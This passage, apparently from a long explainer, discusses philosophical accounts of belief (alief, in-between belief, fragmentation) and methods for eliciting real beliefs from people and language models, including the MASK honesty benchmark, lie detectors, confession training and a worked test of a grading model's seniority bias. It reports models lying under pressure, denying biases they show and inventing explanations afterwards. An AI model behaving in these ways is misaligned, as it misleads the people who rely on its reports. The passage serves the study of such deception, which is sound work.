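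In *Against Alief* (2013), Mandelbaum argues that alief is either nothing new or unable to explain these examples. Gendler describes the alief about the bottle as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". If this is only a chain of associated ideas, it doesn't specify what to avoid, so it can't explain why people were reluctant to drink from one particular cup. If its content is more like "that drink is dangerous", it can explain their reluctance, but then it looks a lot like a belief.

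On Gendler's view, Juliet believes in equality but has aliefs that conflict with it. This explains a moment of surprise well, but Juliet also concludes that a particular essay is weak or that an applicant isn't very clever, and she reasons from these conclusions when she gives a mark or fills a job. Schwitzgebel accepts that a man trembling on a glass floor believes it will hold him, because only a narrow range of his responses conflicts with that belief. Far more of Juliet's responses conflict with what she says.

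He also doubts that explicit judgments follow evidence while automatic reactions don't. A driver who starts using a different car park may soon head for it without thinking. He suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give up a belief in racial equality even if good evidence against it appeared. He cites a 2009 study by Ashby Plant and colleagues in which implicit prejudice against black people fell sharply during Barack Obama's election campaign. The car park example supports his point better than this study, which is weak evidence because Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek found hardly any change in a much larger data set the following year.

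### Neither yes nor no

Schwitzgebel thinks the question "Does Juliet believe that the races are equal?" has no simple answer. He takes a belief to be a cluster of dispositions to speak, act, feel and draw conclusions in certain ways. Juliet has some of the dispositions of someone who believes in racial equality and lacks others, so she is between believing it and not believing it.

He compares Juliet to a computer that runs well unless its owner has recently printed something. A child who wants to play games on it can treat it as stable, but a friend who needs to print a dissertation can't. Similarly, it is fair to say that Juliet believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, but fairer to say that she doesn't if a black student is wondering whether to take her class. A full answer describes where she treats people fairly and where she doesn't.

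Schwitzgebel means this partly as a recommendation about how to use the word "belief". He worries that if we say people believe whatever they sincerely judge, we will too easily think ourselves free of prejudice. As another example, he says he values his family more than his work, but he leaves home early, comes back late and gets more pleasure from his growing prestige than from his son's successes at school.

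Calling Juliet's case "in between" doesn't explain why her dispositions divide where they do, or predict which of them would change if she moved to a different university. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) identify beliefs with representations stored in the mind rather than with sets of dispositions. Those representations could explain why people have the dispositions they do.

The school, though, needs to know in detail what the model does, including whether it gives way after one objection or five, and whether it does so with every pupil. Deciding whether it "really believes" that it stands firm wouldn't answer either question. There may also be no single right analysis of all such cases. *Alief or belief?* (2014) defends a contextual approach, in which different conflicts between words and behaviour need different explanations.

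### Different beliefs for different occasions

David Lewis gave an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he never used them all at once. He said his beliefs were broken into fragments that guided him in different situations. When he put them together, he concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly north-east to south-west.

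This explains how a sensible person can hold contradictory beliefs for years, and it fits many unnoticed gaps. Juliet might draw on one fragment in a seminar about race and another when she marks essays. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* considers a related explanation, in which someone called Jo has an unconscious biased belief that guides her unreflective behaviour and a conscious unbiased one that guides what she plans.

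However, Juliet doesn't always switch from one view to the other. Schwitzgebel points out that, while marking a black student's essay on racial equality, she could agree with its conclusion and undervalue the essay at the same moment. If two parts of her mind are responsible, we need to know how they communicate and how many of her other beliefs they share.

The idea of fragments is attractive for language models because their behaviour depends so much on the conversation. Andrews recommends keeping a model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, throughout a consistency test, because it isn't clear that answers from different roles should agree. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models roles such as "economist" made their choices substantially less consistent. The school's model may answer questions about itself in one way and questions from unhappy pupils in another,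 with nothing to reconcile the two.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these accounts lead to different expectations about what Juliet or the model will do next. None of the philosophers proposes the following tests, but their accounts suggest them:

| If the behaviour comes from | Juliet should | The model should |
|---|---|---|
| an ordinary belief | bet against black students even after careful thought | give way mainly to objections that provide a reason to doubt its answer |
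| an automatic reaction | bet fairly when she has time to think, but still feel surprised by good essays | give way to the wording of an objection, even if it contains no reason |
| a belief used only on some occasions | change one of her views when she considers both together | hold firm when its earlier denial is in the conversation |

The bets could be on who will do best in an exam that somebody else marks without seeing names. Staff could test the model by copying Rozin's trick with the labels. If a pupil writes, "I'm not saying you're wrong," and the model apologises and changes its decision, it is probably responding more to the word "wrong" than to the sentence.

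The results described earlier don't settle this question for models. Gemma kept its first answer more often when it was shown that answer, which fits the last row, but many models followed their own ranking of values less closely when reminded of it. Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice suggests that ordinary reconsideration isn't the whole explanation either.

Other disagreements are mostly about words. Suppose Juliet bets against black students even after careful thought, and keeps doing so when someone points out the conflict. Hunter could say she has a racist belief, and Schwitzgebel could say she only partly believes in equality, but both would expect the same bets and marks from her. Moran's account mainly explains why her students can hold her to what she says, rather than predicting what she will do. Since she has committed herself to equality, she can't defend an unfair mark by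 saying that it reflects what she thinks deep down.

### Could there be no belief to find?

These accounts all start from an agent with settled tendencies or beliefs, but sometimes an agent may have no settled ones. Models often decline to rank their values, and questioning can create a new preference.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) demonstrates this with a guessing game. Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

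A standard language model's state depends only on the text it has processed, and that text was identical in every run. For the model to have already chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another, the runs would have had to differ before the question, and they didn't. So the models hadn't forgotten an earlier choice or lied about it.

Shkolnikov then wrote a choice into the conversation: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." When he asked for the number, the models now gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When he asked for the item itself, each model got it right in all 160 trials. In another version, the model picked an option, its choice stayed in the conversation, and it stuck to that choice about 99% of the time. So the models could keep a secret choice, but in the first version they hadn't made one.

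In the first version, asking repeatedly produced different answers. Other researchers had interpreted a similar pattern as a model's belief drifting over time. Writing a choice into the conversation nearly eliminated the drift.

The argument from identical text is stronger than the results from two models, since it applies to any standard model that writes nothing between the instruction and "DONE". A model that first reasoned in writing could make its choice there. The argument rules out only choices that differ from one run to another. Training could have given every run the same slight leaning towards option 7. The school model's tendency to deny that it gives way could be like that leaning, so the experiment doesn't show that models have no beliefs. The models in the game also differ from Juliet, who has many firm tendencies that point in different directions, because they had made no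 choice.

A model's answer on one occasion may also not be the one it is most likely to give, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. The usual settings often made a false answer impossible. When a false answer was possible, about a fifth of the answers were false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. One extension granted under pressure is therefore weak evidence that the school's model tends to give way.

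Its explanation afterwards may be weaker still. In the guessing game, the models gave reasons that fitted whatever choice was already in the conversation. When Shkolnikov had supplied a reason in advance, they reported that one. If the school's model grants the extension and then says that the pupil's argument convinced it, it may have come up with that reason only when asked.

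## How can real beliefs be elicited from people and AI systems?

When an agent's decisions contradict what it says about itself, it may be sincerely mistaken, or it may be hiding what it knows. An investigator needs to find out which first. Someone who is hiding a bias may admit it if she has less to lose, but reassurance won't get an admission from someone who doesn't know she is biased.

### Getting people to say what they know

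The recruiter who favours elite universities says that a candidate's university does not affect her decisions. The simplest check is to ask her and her colleagues again on unsigned forms. If some of them then admit to a preference that none of them would admit to a manager, they were hiding it. But people may not believe that a form is really anonymous.

A *list experiment* protects respondents better because it asks how many statements on a list are true of them, without asking which. Suppose half of 1,000 recruiters see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I prefer applicants from famous universities". If the average count is 1.9 in the first half and 2.2 in the second, about 30% of recruiters have this preference and know it. If only 10% admit it when asked directly, roughly 20% are hiding it.

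This protection makes the estimate less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.06, so the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 42%. The method also can't identify which recruiters have the preference.

Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced the *bogus pipeline* in 1971. The experimenter connects participants to a machine and convinces them that it can detect their true attitudes. They expect it to expose a lie, so they have a reason to answer honestly. In an experiment that Sigall and Richard Page published the same year, white American students described black people less favourably when connected to such a machine than without it. The method requires deceiving people, and some may admit to more than they believe because they fear that the machine's reading will differ from their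 answer.

Investigators can also pay for accuracy. The company could ask the recruiter how many percentage points an elite university adds to an applicant's chances, then test her with matched pairs and pay her £100 minus a tenth of the squared error. She expects to earn most by giving her best estimate. If she believes the answer is 25 but says 0, she expects to earn £62.50 less than if she had said 25. But payment may also make her think harder, so a different answer doesn't prove that she was hiding her real belief before.

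None of these methods can reveal something a person doesn't know. A recruiter who sincerely thinks she ignores which university a candidate attended won't count the statement that she considers it, and she will bet that it has zero effect on her decisions.

### Do the same methods work on models?

Blandfort and Pawar tried several of these methods. Their list experiment found no hidden knowledge, as described earlier, and promising anonymity didn't weaken the models' denials either. They also used randomised response, in which chance sometimes dictates the answer, so no single "yes" is incriminating. This revealed something about when one model gives in to users, but only through how often it chose the deniable answer. The method didn't work for the other models.

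Asking the question in slang and adding that models do this all the time had a similarly limited effect. Llama 4 Maverick stopped flatly denying that it would misuse its tools under pressure, and its forecasts then correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. Other models kept denying it or gave answers unrelated to what they did. In general, prompts that pushed models to admit more made their forecasts less accurate. An admission is therefore good evidence of hidden knowledge only if it matches the model's behaviour better than the denial did.

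Models were also more likely to deny a behaviour when the question made it sound worse. When Blandfort and Pawar spelled out that scoring points in their exam meant choosing the wrong answer, Gemini's average forecast of how often it would choose that answer fell from 75% to 0%.

Paying a model for accuracy is hard because nobody knows whether it cares about money. Wang and colleagues instead had models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. In one experiment the researchers cut the work short to save money, but the models couldn't have known this when they chose. Economists call a method *incentive-compatible* if people do best by revealing what they really prefer. Having a model choose between tasks is incentive-compatible only if the model cares which task it gets.

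### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs. They define a belief as the answer a model gives to a factual question when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that would benefit.
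2. They ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they conclude that the model has no belief about the matter and so can't lie about it.
3. Another language model works out what each answer claims. If the claim made under pressure differs from the belief, it counts as a lie.

The prompts avoid phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which might change the model's mind rather than tempt it to lie.

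In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Honesty scores have since improved substantially. The best score on the public leaderboard, Scale AI's *MASK*, was 96.13% in September 2025, and the best on a later version, Scale Labs' *MASK*, is 96.28%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's models, gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

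*The MASK Benchmark* defines a model's honesty score as the percentage of cases in which it doesn't lie, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief raise the score. According to Scale Labs, these make up about 25% to 35% of responses. If they make up 30% and the model lies in another 4%, it scores 96% but makes honest statements in only 66% of cases. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader proposed leaving these cases out and calculating honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies combined. This model would then score 66/70, or 94%, while a model that now scores 60% with the same share of excluded cases would score 30/70, or 43%.

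Scores also depend on what counts as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, compared with 0.67% for Grok 4.5. But xAI used a modified test that doesn't count false statements as lies when the model is obviously playing a role. That is reasonable, since an actor who says he is the king isn't lying, but these figures can't be compared with the leaderboard. An earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Some of the improvement probably comes from the new grading and some from training, since xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that training models to be honest reduces deception.

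MASK tests models on facts about the world, but the same comparison could work for a model's claims about itself if matched pairs supply the true answer. Suppose matched pairs show that graceful apologies sway the school's model. If the model admits this when staff ask neutrally but denies it when told to reassure parents, it is lying to the parents. If it denies it both times, it would count as honest but inaccurate under MASK's definitions, which is how a model with an unnoticed gap would look. The weak point is the neutral question, because developers may have trained a model so thoroughly to disown bias that any question about its own biases pressures it to deny them.

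### Asking follow-up questions

In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed following a model's suspected lie with a fixed list of yes-or-no questions unrelated to it. They trained a simple statistical classifier to recognise the pattern of answers that tends to follow a lie. The training data came from GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie about facts, but the classifier also worked on other models and on some kinds of lie it hadn't been trained on. All of those models are now long out of date.

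Ren and colleagues questioned GPT-4o more directly, by taking it out of its assigned role and asking whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies matched the researchers' classification of the answer as honest or a lie in 83.6% of cases. GPT-4o could therefore usually report a lie once the reason for lying was gone.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), researchers at OpenAI tried to remove a model's reason to hide its faults. They trained it to add a "confession" after its answer, describing any way it had failed to follow its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault. However, this method can't reveal influences that the model is unable to detect.

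Follow-up questions can also mislead, because a model may make up its answer only when asked, as in Shkolnikov's guessing game. This matters less when asking whether a stated fact is true than when asking why the model gave a particular grade.

A false reply also isn't enough to show deceit. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It will trade and then deny it a quarter of the time, although nothing in it favours deception. He suggests comparing false statements that would benefit the model with those that wouldn't. In this case, only a false denial would protect the profits from a trade. If a model often makes false denials but rarely makes false confessions, the benefit may be influencing its answers. A model that tends to say "no" would produce the same pattern, so "yes" should be the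 denial in some of the questions.

Shkolnikov also cites Cooney, Africa and Irving, who argue that researchers should test lie detectors on models that have been shown to hold information that contradicts what they say. Without such tests, a detector's failure to find a lie is weak evidence that a model doesn't know about its bias.

### What different results suggest

The table shows how an investigator might interpret the main patterns when matched pairs have already shown a bias:

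| What the agent does | Likely reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| denies the bias in itself but expects it in similar agents | a flattering view of itself, or concealment | it answers the question about itself with a rule and the question about others with an estimate |
| admits the bias when it has less to lose or more to gain by honesty | concealment | it thought harder, or gave the answer the questioner seemed to want |
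| denies the bias sincerely, as far as anyone can tell, however the question is put | an unnoticed gap | concealment that the methods failed to penetrate |
| gives different answers to the same neutral question | no settled belief | an ambiguous question |

People who describe themselves more favourably than others may be hiding what they believe, or they may sincerely think they are fairer, as people often do. With models, a contrast between answers about themselves and answers about others can also mislead. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of tool misuse, models gave the same flat denial about every model the researchers named, including competitors. Their answers varied only when the question was about AI agents in general, so they weren't specifically protecting themselves.

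When paying for accuracy changes someone's answer, concealment is the best-supported explanation if the new answer is also more accurate. If the true figure is 25 and a recruiter says 0 for a flat fee but 24 when the company pays for accuracy, she almost certainly had some idea of the true figure. If she says 60 when paid for accuracy, she may just have guessed that the company expected a confession.

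Evidence that a gap is unnoticed always rests partly on failing to find signs of awareness, which a better way of asking might reveal. The evidence is stronger for people, because they can lose money by standing by a false denial. With models, it helps to ask about harmless influences too, as the bank could when questioning Claude about loans.

### Does the model favour senior authors?

Suppose a research institute uses a model to grade staff essays from 0 to 100, and wants to know whether the model gives an essay a higher grade when told that the author is senior. The institute has 300 essays. It sets aside 100 for a final test and uses the other 200 to measure the effect.

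The institute prepares three versions of each essay. One says the author is a senior researcher, one says the author is a junior one, and one doesn't mention the author. The model grades each version five times, always in a fresh conversation, and the institute averages the five grades to reduce random variation. The average grades are 74.0 for the senior version, 71.0 for the junior version and 73.5 for the version that doesn't mention the author.

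The gap between senior and junior authors is 3.0 points. If the gap has a standard deviation of 9 points across essays, its standard error is 9/√200, or about 0.64, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.3 points. Most of the gap comes from marking junior authors down. The answer "I don't give senior authors extra marks" would therefore be nearly true, so the institute must ask the model both whether it raises marks for senior authors and whether it lowers them for junior authors. The institute should also repeat the test with other descriptions, such as "has worked in this field for thirty years", to check whether the model is responding to rank or only to the word "junior".

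Next, the institute asks about the model's stated principle. In separate conversations, it asks whether an author's seniority *should* affect the grade, and whether it *does* affect the grades the model gives and by how many points. If the model answers "it depends", the institute asks what it depends on and records any exceptions before asking the model to explain its grades. An answer such as "I expect more of senior authors" would predict a gap in the opposite direction, with lower grades for senior authors. Suppose the model says in 48 of 50 conversations that seniority should not affect the grade and does not.

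The institute then checks whether the model is hiding something. It tells the model in some conversations that it will correct the grades for any bias the model reports, and in others that it will replace a biased grader. If the model admits marking junior authors down only when told the grades will be corrected, and gives roughly the right figure, it was probably concealing what it knew. The model may, however, still say that seniority makes no difference.

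The institute then starts a new conversation and shows the model an essay, the two versions of the author line and the two grades. It asks, "What accounts for the difference?" without mentioning seniority or bias, to avoid suggesting an answer. In some conversations it swaps the grades, so that the junior author seems to have done better, and in others it shows two different grades for the same version. If the model explains the swapped grades as readily as the real ones, its explanations are poor evidence of how it grades.

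The institute also shows the same material to another model. Anyone can see that only the author line differs, so the first model doesn't show self-knowledge by pointing this out.

Suppose the model defends its grades by naming a relevant difference, one of the four replies open to the journal editor. Its stated reason is that a senior researcher can be trusted to have evidence for claims that lack references. This could be a sensible policy, but if it explains the gap in essays with unreferenced claims, adding the references should make the gap disappear. Staff add them to 50 of these essays and have the model grade the new versions. The gap falls only from 3.1 points to 2.9.

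Finally, the institute uses the 100 essays it put aside. Half of them contain unreferenced claims. Before the model grades any, staff write down what each account predicts. If the model's explanation were right, the gap would have to be about 6 points in essays with unreferenced claims and zero in the rest to produce the overall average of 3. The measured gaps turn out to be 2.8 and 3.2 points:

| Account of how the model grades | Predicted gap, unreferenced claims | Predicted gap, all claims referenced | Average squared error |
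|---|---|---|---|
| seniority makes no difference | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| it trusts senior authors' unreferenced claims | 6 | 0 | 10.2 |
| it gives junior authors about 3 points less | 3 | 3 | 0.04 |

The model's explanation does slightly worse than its original denial. The third account does best, although its tiny error is partly luck, because an average over 50 essays has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The score doesn't depend on whether the model or a member of staff proposed the account.

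Blandfort and Pawar's results show why it is worth testing methods on cases that weren't used to develop them. In the cases they used for development, models seemed to predict their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, by 0.21 in one evaluation and 0.17 in another. In the cases they had set aside, the differences were −0.11 and 0.03. They had written down 13 expected results before looking at those cases, and three were wrong.

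### Testing a person instead

A human examiner who grades the same essay twice will probably recognise it, so the institute could instead show her each of 60 essays once and describe half of the authors, chosen at random, as senior. But essays vary in quality, and if her grades have a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 12 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 3.1 points. A bias of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

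If she grades all 60 essays in both versions, several months apart, differences in essay quality cancel out. If the gap between her two grades has a standard deviation of 9 points, the average gap has a standard error of 9/√60, or about 1.2 points, small enough for a reasonable chance of detecting the bias. She may still remember some essays, and the institute should replace any that she says she has seen before.

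She will also get tired, and may grade more harshly or carelessly towards the end of a session. The institute should therefore limit how many essays she grades in a day and divide the essays by senior and junior authors evenly between the beginning and end of each session. Otherwise, the effect of her tiredness could be mistaken for an effect of seniority.

The timing of the question about principles matters more for her than for the model. If the institute asks before she starts grading, she may monitor her own grading for the rest of the study. If it asks straight afterwards, the essays she has just graded may affect her answer. It is better to wait a week or two and ask about a dozen possible influences, so that seniority doesn't stand out. She should agree at the start to join a study whose exact purpose she will learn later.

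The examiner will remember being confronted and may grade differently afterwards, so the institute first has to collect all the grades it needs to judge her explanation, including those for the final test. It also shouldn't swap her grades, because she might come to believe the false record.
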